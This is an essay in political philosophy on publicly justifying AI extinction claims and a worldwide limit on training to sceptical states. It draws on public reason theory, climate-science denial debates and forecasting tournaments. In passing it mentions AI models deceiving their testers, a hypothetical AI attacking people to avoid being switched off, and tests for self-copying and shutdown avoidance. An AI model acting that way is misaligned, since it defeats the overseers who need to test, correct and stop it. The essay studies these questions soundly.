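# Publicly justifying AI catastrophe claims to people and states that reject them

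## What it means to justify a rule to those who reject its premise

An AI catastrophe claim is the claim that artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss, such as people permanently losing control over their own affairs. Some researchers, campaigners and officials who accept the claim want binding rules on the development of the most capable systems. These rules would also bind sceptics, meaning people who have considered the claim and find it unpersuasive. The term implies neither error nor bad faith. Those who want the rules may owe sceptics what political philosophers call public justification, which means giving the people a rule binds sufficient reason, from their own reasonable point of view, to accept it.

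Suppose the government of state A puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 per cent. It wants a worldwide limit on training, the computation that builds a model, so that nobody may train a system above a certain size. The government of state B has examined A's arguments and thinks the chance is negligible. B also has a growing AI industry, hospitals that want better diagnostic tools and a neighbouring rival. A cannot leave B out of the limit, because a system able to kill everyone could do so from B's territory as easily as from A's.

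A's ministers might say that a rule is justified because their estimate is correct, but B's ministers are just as sure of theirs. If A instead waits for B to agree, any government could block the rule by refusing, for good reasons or bad ones. Public reason is the family of views that set a standard between truth and consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the test is whether the people subject to a rule could reasonably accept it, not whether they already have or whether the rule is right.

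### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked how citizens who will never agree about religion or morality can bind one another by law. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) argued that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe their reasons for it are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons. Making the reasons understood does not meet the second condition. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, the theologian whom the authorities in Geneva executed for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. B's ministers can likewise follow A's whole argument for the limit, but on Rawls's principle A has still not done enough to justify it.

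The principle does not require agreement. Once officials and citizens have argued in this way and voted, the majority's law binds the minority, including people who think a different law would have been more reasonable. Rawls also confined the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, roughly the structure of government, basic rights and the distribution of important resources. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Quong and Charles Larmore, apply it to coercive law in general. A worldwide limit on training restricts inquiry, shifts wealth between countries and, if A is right, determines whether anyone survives, so the requirement probably covers it even on Rawls's narrower reading.

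Many writers in this tradition add a presumption against coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes the philosopher Stanley Benn as saying that "the burden of justification falls on the interferer". This seems to put the whole burden of justification, the duty to give others reasons for what one does to them, on A. But if A's estimate is anywhere near right, B's refusal exposes A's people to a risk they have not accepted, so B may owe them a justification too.

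### Who counts as reasonable

In Rawls's technical sense, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. They also accept the burdens of judgment, his term for the sources of disagreement among people who think well and in good faith, and the limits these burdens place on what they may force on others. People can be reasonable in this sense without being clever or right. B's government is reasonable if it would honour fair terms and accepts that A's officials could have reached 10 per cent by honest, competent thinking. A has to make the same allowance for B, so a minister in A who regards every sceptic as either stupid or in the pay of the industry is not reasonable.

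Rawls listed six burdens, and most of them fit the quarrel between A and B closely:

- Evidence is often complex and conflicting. A model may pass a hard examination in mathematics and then fail at a simple errand.
- People can agree on which considerations matter and still weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague and have hard cases. Two officials can both fear "loss of control" and mean quite different events by it.
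- A person's whole experience of life shapes how he or she assesses evidence. Someone who has spent twenty years repairing software will hear A's forecast differently from someone who has spent them studying nuclear accidents.
- There are moral considerations on both sides of a question. A limit on training might delay treatments for people who are ill now.
- Any institution can give effect to only so many values.

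Rawls used the list mainly to explain why people stay divided over religion, philosophy and the good life. The first item on it concerns empirical evidence, but that alone does not settle whether a disputed probability deserves the same protection as a disputed faith, or whether anyone must justify factual premises to people who deny them. The argument over climate science bears directly on this.

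### Common sense and uncontroversial science

Rawls set a rule for the facts used in public argument as well as the values. He held that citizens arguing about fundamental matters should rely on "plain truths now widely accepted, or available, to citizens generally", including the conclusions of science when they are not controversial. He ruled out elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium if economists dispute them. The idea is that nobody should have to live under a law if they could believe its grounds only by joining a school of thought.

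In *On the Public Reason of the Society of Peoples*, Brown (2010) applies the rule to a case where the science is settled. He imagines the leader of a rich country who wants developing countries exempt from cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, and argues that the chance of severe climate impacts in the next 50 to 100 years is almost nil. Brown classes this as a non-public reason because it contradicts the probabilities that the international scientific community accepts. Even if the leader sincerely believes it, it cannot justify a policy that affects everyone else.

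Brown's leader goes wrong by departing from an accepted estimate, but A and B have no accepted estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe to depart from. Read strictly, the rule bars A from using the 10 per cent figure and B from using the negligible one. As *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out, Rawls also never explained when a piece of science counts as non-controversial, or why controversial science should stay out of political justification. A single vocal dissenter presumably does not make a finding controversial, while dissent from half of a field presumably does. Much of the argument over AI falls between those two cases.

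Critics of public reason call this kind of gap incompleteness. Shared reasons may give no answer to a question, or may support several answers without showing which is best. In the case of the training limit, the gap favours B, because if neither side may cite its probability and coercion needs a special justification, there will be no limit. A can fairly object that this settles the question by a rule of argument, without anyone having argued it.

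### Reasons that others can assess

One response is to require something weaker than settled science. Writers on public justification distinguish three tests for reasons, which the *Public Justification* entry orders by strictness. A reason is intelligible if other people can see that it counts as a reason for the person who gives it, by that person's own standards. It is accessible if they can assess it as a reason by shared standards, even if they reject the conclusion. It is shareable if it counts as a reason for everybody by those shared standards. Accessibility is the most common requirement and the most useful one here, because it allows A to offer B an argument that B goes on to reject.

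Kugelberg (2021), in *Civic equality as a democratic basis for public reason*, illustrates the difference with three citizens debating assisted dying. Anna, a liberal egalitarian, thinks a ban is the best way to care for the vulnerable. Beatrice, a Christian, thinks caring for the vulnerable means permitting assisted dying. Each can still take up the other's reason and test it. Clare says that life is a gift from God and that ending it early is a sin. Beatrice can argue with Clare about scripture, but Anna can only answer that she does not believe in Clare's God, which rejects the reason without engaging with it. Kugelberg thinks the state wrongs citizens like Anna in a distinctive way when it bases a law on grounds they cannot properly engage with, because it fails to treat them as equals of those who can.

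He also loosens the test by requiring only that each citizen can assess a reason by some standard of their own, rather than by a standard they all share. He expects that this will seldom make a difference in practice, but it might between A and B, whose officials weigh evidence differently.

### A disagreement about evidence

Philosophers call a disagreement deep when the parties share no standards that could settle it. Disputes over whether a drug works are seldom deep, since both sides know roughly what a good trial would look like. The event that A fears has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. A's officials therefore reason much as an engineer does about an unbuilt bridge, from how the system works to what might go wrong and how bad the failure would be. B's officials reason more like an insurer, and regard a hazard with no recorded losses as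 not yet demonstrated. Both are ordinary, respectable ways of thinking about danger.

A and B will not necessarily come to agree over time. Suppose A's government spreads its 10 per cent estimate evenly over thirty years, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. To be consistent, it should then lower its estimate for the remaining twenty years to about 7 per cent, but B will take the same ten years as confirmation of its original view. They may also read laboratory results differently. If researchers catch a model deceiving its testers, A's officials see an early warning, while B's may see a product of the test's design. The catastrophe itself would not bring agreement either, because nobody would survive it.

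So A's case is intelligible to B, and parts of it are accessible too. The two governments share logic, arithmetic and a good deal of experimental method, and they could agree on what a given model did on a given day. But they lack shared standards for the later step, where A's officials move from many such findings to a probability of human extinction. Some public justification theorists hold that reasonable people can dispute standards of inference just as they dispute values. Their usual examples are religious, however, and people do not usually propose worldwide treaties based on their interpretation of scripture.

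Disputing a standard of evidence is different from scorning evidence. In *Public Deliberation, Public Reason and Concern for Truth*, Weithman discusses the broadcaster Laura Ingraham, who dismissed a lack of supporting clinical trials during the COVID-19 pandemic by joking that scientists want a controlled study of whether the sky is blue. He argues that contempt for truth, or indifference to the methods of reaching it, undermines public deliberation and puts reasoned agreement out of reach in a crisis. A sceptic who asks what A would count as evidence against its own forecast shows concern for truth and for how to reach it. The question is fair, and A should have an answer ready.

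### What a sceptic may be rejecting

B may refuse for reasons unrelated to the probability. A government could grant that AI might kill everyone and still reject a limit on training because it thinks the limit would drive the work into secret facilities, or slow research on defences more than research on dangers. It could also accept both the estimate and the limit but deny that A has any right to decide for B. For example, few governments would like a treaty whose thresholds A's companies had helped to draft.

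These objections call for different answers, and answering one may not help with another. Better evidence about how models behave bears on the probability of catastrophe, while evidence about inspections, costs and evasion bears on the remedy. An objection to A's authority calls for a procedure that B could accept as fair. A better forecast from A won't satisfy officials whose real complaint is about who took part in the decision. Epistemic proceduralists hold that a decision can bind even those who think it mistaken, provided that it came from a generally acceptable procedure that tends to get things right.

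It also follows that B could go on rejecting the probability and still have reason to accept the rule.

### One rule, different reasons

Theorists of public justification often start from the principle that a law coercing members of a public is justified if and only if each member has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when it supports the law and nothing the person knows or values defeats it. Theorists disagree mainly about whether everyone must have the same reason.

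On the consensus view, people's reasons for accepting a law must at least come from a shared set. The strictest version requires everyone to accept the law for the same reason. A weaker version, closer to Rawls, lets Albert support a law for the sake of equal opportunity and Betty support it for the sake of religious freedom, provided that each recognises the other's reason as a good one. A and B would reach a consensus justification if both accepted the training limit because they thought that no state should build a system it cannot reliably switch off.

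Convergence theorists allow people to accept a rule for completely different reasons. Gerald Gaus developed the position, and Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, defended it against the more popular consensus view. The standard comparison is with trade. Someone who has apples and wants bananas can exchange with someone who has bananas and wants apples, though neither shares the other's reason for trading. A and B would reach a convergence justification if A accepted the limit to prevent extinction and B accepted it to hold back a neighboring rival.

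Convergence is attractive when the disagreement is deep because B never has to adopt A's way of judging evidence. It also gives B a stronger veto. *Democratising Public Reason* (Kugelberg 2021) traces the difference to what each camp examines. Rawls and his followers look at the reasons people offer for a law, so a citizen can think the law wrong and still admit that its supporters have justified it. For Gaus and Vallier, each citizen must have reason to accept the law itself. If the limit burdens B heavily and B sees no benefit that outweighs the burden, then by their test A has failed to justify it, however fair A's arguments were.

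Critics such as Quong object that convergence depends on the contested idea that a consideration can justify something to one person and not to another. Others worry that people who support a law for private reasons give their neighbours little assurance that they will keep supporting it. That objection has some force for treaties. If B signed to hold back its rival, and the rival's AI industry then collapsed, B would lose its reason to stay. But B's interest might last for decades, and a state can also gradually abandon a shared reason.

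Both camps also have to say what a person's "own lights" are. If people's present opinions counted as they stand, obstinacy or confusion could defeat any law, so theorists imagine people with better information and reasoning. Gaus improves them only modestly, to what they would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning. Joseph Raz, a critic of the whole approach, doubted that any stable point exists between people's actual agreement and plain rational justification. A and B show why he might be right, since with enough imagined improvement each side can claim that the other would agree with it. A's ministers will say that a well-informed B would come to accept 10 per cent, and B's ministers will say that a well-informed A would be less alarmed.

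### Citizens, persons and states

So far A and B have belonged to the same society, which is the case most of the theory was built for. Theorists usually take the public to be the members of a single nation-state, partly for simplicity and partly, the *Public Justification* entry suggests, out of an implicit nationalism. Rawls's political relationship holds between citizens who enter their society by birth, leave it by death, and hold its power together.

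Rawls did extend the idea to relations between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). There the parties are peoples, that is, organised societies, and a liberal people owes other peoples reasons they can share when it justifies its conduct toward them. This duty extends to societies that are not liberal but are what Rawls calls "decent", meaning that they have no aggressive aims, secure human rights and have a public system of law. If B is neither liberal nor decent, it is hard to see why A would owe it such reasons, yet a worldwide limit would be of little use without B.

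Whether a rule can be justified depends on whom it must be justified to. If A's government addresses only its own citizens, it can win an election and legislate, but its laws won't bind people in other countries. If it addresses states, B's government answers for everyone in B, and a frightened minority or even majority there has no say. Some philosophers would include everyone a rule affects who is willing to argue respectfully, and both extinction and a worldwide limit affect everyone. Even then, public reason theorists tend to omit future generations, who on A's view have the most to lose.

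Inside a state, a fair vote can bind the people who lose it, but A and B also have no common legislature to hold such a vote. B is therefore free to decline, and A must either bargain or apply pressure. Brown counts some of that pressure as coercion, and cites the American threat, after the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, to withhold adaptation funds from countries that had opposed the accord. If such threats count as coercion, the demand for justification applies across borders too. A's government cannot avoid that demand by saying that B is free not to sign while it restricts B's access to chips until B does.

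Assurance is also weaker between states, where there may be nobody to check that each side complies. Reasonable people keep fair terms on condition that others keep them, so B could be reasonable in Rawls's sense and still refuse because it doubts that its rival would comply.

Some writers apply public reason more widely in international life. Brown would require multinational corporations, scientific institutes and campaigning organisations, as well as governments, to give public reasons. For AI, this would include the companies that train the models. Langvatn's *Should International Courts Use Public Reason?* asks whether public reason is a suitable ideal for these courts and what such a standard could contain.

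### Societies far from the ideal

Rawls wrote about a well-ordered constitutional democracy, whose citizens mostly accept the ideal already. Actual societies are not like that, and the most serious doubt about the approach is that it may permit the opposite of what it is meant to achieve when applied to them.

One defense of public reason, which the philosopher Blain Neufeld gives, is that it promotes political autonomy. People are autonomous in this sense when they live under decisions that rest on reasons they accept. But public reason can reduce autonomy. Suppose sixty people in a society of a hundred share a religious doctrine and make laws based on it, for reasons the other forty don't accept. The society then switches to public reason, but only half of each group accepts reasons of that kind. Twenty people in the old minority gain autonomy and thirty in the old majority lose it, so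 the number of autonomous people falls from sixty to fifty. If the purpose of public reason is political autonomy, this society should have kept its religious laws.

The AI catastrophe claim raises the same difficulty as the doctrine. A large bloc of governments that shared A's fears could limit training everywhere because of those fears and call the result self-government. A bloc of sceptics could likewise refuse every limit and call that self-government.

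A first reply is that people should use public reason now, arguing in public terms so that more people will accept such terms later. But those who bear the burden may die before anyone benefits, and nobody can promise that anyone will. *Public Reason and Political Autonomy*, a review of Neufeld's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls his vision attractive but asks whether it is realistic enough.

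A better reply, drawing on Rawls's own work, redefines autonomy. People govern themselves when they live under principles they would give themselves as free and equal citizens, setting aside which doctrine they hold and how many others hold it. The sixty never had that kind of autonomy under their religious laws, so they lose none of it when those laws go. Accepting a reason is no longer enough, because the reason must also be of the right sort. I think this answers the doubt, at least logically. But real people's acceptance now counts for less, which brings back Raz's worry that the approach no longer addresses anyone in particular.

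Between A and B, the reply depends on whether A's government would accept its own argument if B made it. Suppose that B's ministers announced a 10 per cent chance that a worldwide limit would hand permanent power to whichever tyrant cheated on it, and claimed that this gave B the right to forbid A from regulating its own laboratories. A would want to know where the number came from, who had checked it and why B should be the judge. B can put the same questions to A. An estimate alone therefore cannot justify A's rule, and a denial alone cannot justify B's refusal. A could instead offer a standard for admitting claims of risk that both governments would accept before they knew whose claim it would favour.

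## Climate science: when rejecting a risk assessment counts as unreasonable

A and B need a standard for admitting claims of risk that neither government has tailored to its own position. Climate science may supply one, since governments have argued over it for decades and several philosophers hold that outright denial of its main findings is unreasonable. If their reasons also applied to AI, A could stop arguing with B's ministers, as it could with people who deny that the planet is warming. But this matters only if A owes B a justification of its factual claims. On one view, those who make a coercive rule must justify its moral premises to the people it binds, but not its factual premises.

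### The case for leaving facts out

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that people dispute right and wrong "both by the pen and the sword" but do not dispute geometry, because nobody's ambition or profit depends on it. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, finds the same attitude in most modern public reason theory and distinguishes two arguments for it.

One argument for allowing policy to rest on disputed factual claims is that factual beliefs matter too little to the people who hold them. Harry Brighouse argued in 1998 that revising a deep moral belief may change a person's identity, while revising an empirical belief does not. Andrew Lister thinks that a law based on a disputed theory of supply and demand does not raise the moral concern that a law based on someone else's idea of salvation does. On this view, A may use its 10 per cent figure however strongly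 B disputes it. But B may then use any figure it likes. Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Javier Milei have called climate change a Chinese hoax, a Marxist conspiracy and a socialist lie, respectively. Bellolio points out that a theory with no standards for factual premises gives nobody grounds to object when leaders base policy on such claims.

The other argument is that experts can settle factual disputes. People who disagree about whether a bridge will hold can ask an engineer, but no comparable authority exists for disputes about abortion. On this view, anyone who still disagrees after the experts have answered is mistaken. Catriona McKinnon, a political philosopher, wrote in 2012 that denying either recent global warming or its human causes falls "outside the limits of reasonable disagreement in climate change science". Lawrence Torcello had written more broadly the year before that "it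 is never reasonable to disregard expert opinion in favor of non-expert". The argument works only if the experts largely agree with one another and the public recognises them as experts.

### Bellolio's duty to justify facts

Bellolio rejects both arguments. He defends a Liberal Duty of Factual Justification, which requires public reason liberals to justify the factual premises of coercive rules just as they justify the moral ones. He gives three reasons for this duty.

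His Inseparability Argument holds that facts and values are mixed together. St Paul told the Corinthians that their faith was in vain if Christ had not risen, which makes a way of life depend on a historical event. Values also affect factual beliefs, because people tend to accept information that fits their worldview. In the United States, a person's position on climate change tends to go with their positions on abortion, guns and immigration, and it signals which group they belong to. The argument is a good answer to Brighouse for beliefs like these, but most factual beliefs don't signal group membership. And if the duty arises because a fact has become part of people's identity, a lobby can create the duty by making the fact partisan. The argument may also do little to help B, whose ministers could probably change their minds about the probability of an AI catastrophe without changing their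 identity.

The Equivalence of Public Reasons Argument is stronger. A law usually follows from both a moral premise and a factual premise, so a fault in either undermines it. Bellolio takes an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For centuries popes claimed political authority over western Europe under a decree of the emperor Constantine. Their moral premise was that people ought to respect ancient decrees, and their factual premise was that Constantine had issued this one. Scholars later found that someone at the papal court had forged it in the eighth century, and the claim collapsed although nobody had refuted the moral premise.

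A's case has the same structure. Both governments want humanity to survive, so the argument for a training limit depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe, and exempting that probability from justification would exempt nearly the whole case. But Bellolio's premises don't fully support his conclusion, because facts may need a different kind of justification from values. One could hold that a factual premise must meet the standards of competent inquiry, while a moral premise must be acceptable to the people who live under the rule. Bellolio's argument therefore shows that A must defend its estimate, but not that the defense must satisfy B.

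Competent inquirers also bring values to their work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many political leaders said they were following the science. Bellolio cites Eric Winsberg and colleagues, who observed that scientists tended to give the harms of the virus more weight than economic disruption or lost freedoms because of what they study. Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* starts from the growing agreement among philosophers that science cannot be free of value judgements, and argues that scientists who advise policy makers should therefore follow public reason themselves. An adviser who tells A's cabinet that a 10 per cent risk is intolerable is making a value judgement, even if the 10 per cent came from careful research.

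Bellolio's third argument, from epistemic pluralism, challenges the appeal to experts. Citizens disagree about what counts as reliable knowledge as well as about how to live, and Rawls's idea of a reasonable person doesn't require them to be good thinkers. Tim Fowler notes that people who believe in a flat earth can be law-abiding and politically engaged. Neil Levy argues that conservatives who reject the expert view of global warming reason no worse than liberals who accept it. Both groups defer to people they consider knowledgeable and well disposed towards them, and the liberals happen to have chosen people who are right. Bellolio therefore calls the conservatives "epistemically unlucky" rather than unreasonable.

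Bad luck may excuse a person for holding a belief, but it gives the belief no weight against a policy. Bellolio agrees that governments need not accommodate the view that climate change is a hoax. He says that people who hold it are still entitled to a justification, but leaves how to provide one to later work. If the justification has to succeed by their own standards, a determined denier can veto any climate law. If it only has to address them honestly, in terms they can assess, a government could fulfil the duty without persuading the denier. *Should liberal communities respect bad believers* (2024) describes the same problem. Some citizens who doubt central findings of climate science are not plainly irrational, yet there are strong reasons to base policy on those findings. Only the second, weaker reading of the duty seems compatible with both points.

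### When people disagree about one fact

Kappel's *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy* (2017) shows how hard it is to find a decision that both sides of a factual dispute would respect. He imagines a society of Affirmers and Deniers who share every value relevant to a policy and disagree only about one factual proposition. They have debated it for a long time, and each group can explain to itself how the other could seem rational and still be badly wrong.

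Kappel asks what would make a policy legitimate, so that people who think it mistaken still have some reason to comply. People on both sides of the disagreement would have to be able to recognise the policy as legitimate, and the method for choosing it would have to do better than chance at finding the right one. He tests eight methods against these and three other requirements, and each falls short in at least some realistic cases.

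Affirmers and Deniers can't settle their dispute by picking the policy that fits the truth, because they disagree about what the truth is. A majority vote is likely to be correct if voters are more likely to be right than wrong, but the losing side will deny that they are. Elected leaders could adopt whatever factual view they think fit, but their choice might have no connection with the truth. Experts can decide if both groups trust the same ones, but Affirmers will doubt the expertise of anyone inclined to deny the proposition, and Deniers will doubt the expertise of anyone inclined to affirm it.

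The groups might also look for a compromise. Kappel imagines choosing a holiday with his wife. He prefers Denmark, she prefers Poland, and each ranks Italy second, so they go to Italy. This kind of compromise requires more than two options, so A and B would do better to discuss a range of measures, such as inspections or a duty to report accidents, than to vote for or against a worldwide limit.

Or the groups could set the disputed fact aside and reason from the beliefs they share, roughly as Rawls recommended for controversial science. Kappel objects that this ignores the fact that the right policy depends on. Affirmers who believe the climate is changing dangerously would have little reason to respect a policy that ignored the danger. The same would be true of A's citizens if the two governments agreed to discuss AI without mentioning catastrophe.

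Kappel argues that a government that leaves emissions unrestricted has also chosen a policy and must somehow justify it, given what people know about the climate. If he is right, B has to defend having no limit just as A has to defend having one. He also suggests that legitimacy might be a weighty reason for a policy rather than a condition that every policy must meet. If it were a condition, a society that found no legitimate option would have to adopt no policy at all, which he calls absurd.

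### Science that outsiders can check

Expert judgement is the obvious way to settle a technical question, but most citizens cannot follow it. McKinnon argued in her 2012 book that Rawls's restriction to common sense would therefore keep scientific judgements out of political debate. Badano and Bonotti (2019), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, reply that a scientific reason is accessible if a person of normal abilities could have learned to check it. A lawyer, for example, could have studied climate science and learned enough to recognise a climatologist's gross errors, though not enough to advance the field. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, takes a similar view, drawing on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea that science is a refinement of everyday reasoning.

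Badano and Bonotti argue that people need to share general standards and agree on where those standards apply. They take five such standards from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. Hardly anyone denies that such standards apply to claims about the climate, whereas many agnostics think that no shared standard can test claims about God.

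Badano and Bonotti also reject Rawls's condition that scientific conclusions must be uncontroversial. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but disagree sharply about the time frame and about what cutting emissions could achieve in each region. Legislators who had to ignore every disputed finding could use very little of the science. So expert disagreement alone does not prevent A from citing its 10 per cent.

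A can also draw some help from how they treat a dispute in medicine. Some researchers accept evidence about how a treatment works in the body, while others insist on randomised trials, but both groups want accurate, consistent theories. Similarly, A's officials reason from how AI systems work, while B's want a record of losses. The parallel is imperfect because doctors can eventually run the trial.

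### What climate deniers have to reject

Rejecting an argument is not unreasonable merely because the argument is accessible. McKinnon (2016), in *Should we tolerate climate denial?*, defines denial narrowly, as the deliberate and deceptive misrepresentation of climate science, and excludes minority positions within normal scientific disagreement. She mainly targets organised denial funded by the fossil fuel industry. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank, published reports that imitated those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, but reviewed only papers by deniers. Exxon's executives knew in the late 1970s that carbon dioxide causes warming, and the company later spent more than $20 million on denial and on defeating climate legislation.

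Such conduct is dishonest, but it does not make dishonest the 35 per cent of Americans who, in a 2014 survey that Kappel cites, saw no solid evidence of climate change. If sincere doubters are unreasonable, it must be because of the evidence they reject. McKinnon says that before acting on a scientific claim people usually want to know that researchers used proper methods and that most scientists in the field agree. Climate science meets both conditions, and two other features strengthen its case:

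- **Consensus.** Of the peer-reviewed papers published between 1991 and 2011 that took a position, 97 per cent held that climate change was happening and that humans were causing it. The count is old and omits papers that took no position, but the IPCC's 2021 report called human influence on warming "unequivocal".
- **Observation.** The warming has already begun. The IPCC put the average global surface temperature in 2011–2020 at about 1.1 degrees Celsius above that of the late nineteenth century.
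- **Tested models.** Researchers check climate models by hindcasting, which means running a model over past decades and comparing the result with what happened. Only runs that include human influences match the changes observed since 1850.
- **Government approval.** IPCC authors assess the published research and draft a summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line and must agree on the wording, while the authors make sure that it stays faithful to the full report.

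Having governments approve the findings sentence by sentence adds no evidence about the climate, and the need for agreement can soften the wording. But it partly solves Kappel's problem about experts, because governments that disagree about climate policy, including oil exporters, have accepted the same body's findings. A government that later dismisses those findings as foreign propaganda has to explain why its own delegates approved them. It also can't blame bad epistemic luck as easily as a private citizen can, since it can employ scientists to check the findings.

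### The same tests applied to AI

The claim that AI may cause human extinction does not meet the test of consensus, because experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's systems, but Hinton and Bengio have warned of extinction while LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced. It is also less clear than in climate science who the experts are. A researcher who trains models knows a great deal about how they behave, but may know little about how societies respond to disasters or how a government would regain control of a power grid.

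The claim also fails the test of observation, because no AI catastrophe has happened. One degree of warming is a smaller amount of what people fear at three degrees. A and B disagree about whether a model that deceives its testers is likewise a small version of losing control.

The argument for AI catastrophe does better on tested models, at least for some of its steps. Researchers can train two versions of a system, one with and one without a feature they suspect of causing deception, and compare their behavior, much as climate scientists run a model with and without human emissions. A could publish predictions about such experiments in advance and let B's scientists check them. But no experiment covers the final step from misbehaving models to extinction.

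Governments have also only partly endorsed claims about AI catastrophe. They have signed summit declarations acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI. But governments have not agreed line by line on how likely such a catastrophe is, so A cannot show that B's own delegates accepted a statement of its probability.

B's ministers can therefore reject the 10 per cent without rejecting a consensus, a measured trend or a finding they had approved. They resemble a person who accepts that the planet is warming but doubts that the warming will end civilisation, and few people would call that person a climate denier. The ministers would be closer to denial if they claimed, without evidence, that researchers had invented well-documented test results. A's officials would also misrepresent the science if they told the public that experts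 agree on a 10 per cent chance of extinction, just as deniers do when they say that climatologists disagree about whether humans cause warming.

### Expert disagreement as a reason for concern

A can reply that B does not need to accept A's estimate. When experts disagree about whether something will kill everyone, the disagreement is itself a reason to worry. Suppose B's ministers think there is a one in ten chance that A's experts are right to put the risk at 10 per cent, and that otherwise the risk is zero. They should then estimate the overall risk at 1 per cent. To estimate it at one in a million, they would have to be 99.999 per cent sure that A's experts are wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a technology changing so quickly.

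McKinnon's account of denial strengthens the reply. One of the tactics she describes is demanding certainty, so that any disagreement among scientists becomes a reason to do nothing. She answers that people rarely wait for certainty before acting, in politics or in private life. B's ministers would make the same mistake if they argued that a limit must be unjustified because experts are divided.

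B can object that this reasoning would let a handful of qualified alarmists demand precautions against almost anything. Kappel's other example shows that precaution can do harm. In a 2010 survey, 59 per cent of people in the European Union disagreed that genetically modified food was safe for their families, although no regulator or study had documented a risk. European politicians adopted restrictive rules, partly in response, and critics say these have discouraged research that could help to feed a growing population. The alarm there came mainly from the public, so A's reply, which concerns disagreement among experts, would not have supported the rules. B's own laboratories rely on the technical work of some of the alarmed AI researchers, and B would need a good reason to trust their results but give their warnings no weight.

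B could argue that skill in building AI systems does not carry over to predicting their effects on society, or that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Either point would justify giving the warnings less weight, but hardly ignoring them. B might also apply the same arithmetic to the danger that a tyrant cheats on the limit and gains permanent power. So A's reply gives B a reason to take precautions, especially cheap, easily reversed ones, but it does not show that B should accept a worldwide limit on training.

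## Extinction forecasts: can a rule rest on a contested probability?

A's reply to B's ministers depended on what experts believe about the risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute made an unusually careful attempt to find out. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and drew 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. The organisers wanted to know what each group believed and whether either could persuade the other.

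### The 2022 tournament

Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for both accuracy and persuasive reasons. Accuracy was hard to reward on the long-range questions, because nobody could wait until 2100 for the results and nobody would be alive to be paid for a correct forecast of extinction. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for those questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted the others best scored highest. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) presents the method as a test of judgement on topics that are hard to score objectively.

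Reciprocal scoring works if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Neither condition is certain here. Superforecasters outscored the experts, but mainly by predicting other superforecasters well, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. Superforecasters are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

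On the extinction question, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1 per cent or less. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) treat this spread as a sign that the numbers are guesses.

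In the teams' written reasons, doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and AI to improve security as well as threaten it. More worried participants replied that such a system might attack first to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to live, and that it might need to succeed only once.

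The groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share of each. So people who put the probability at 0.38 per cent and people who put it at 3 per cent could support the same next step. But agreeing on how to divide extra resources is much easier than agreeing on a limit, because dividing them restricts nobody.

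Four months of argument barely moved either group. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect an embarrassing correction. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. These findings count against the worried participants in particular, but people who put the risk near zero won't face a correction before 2100 either.

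### Why the two sides stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and only one subject, the risk from AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the specialists, who therefore probably do not represent AI experts in general. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that the arguments had not caused their changes.

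Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it. The participants looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning that answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap.

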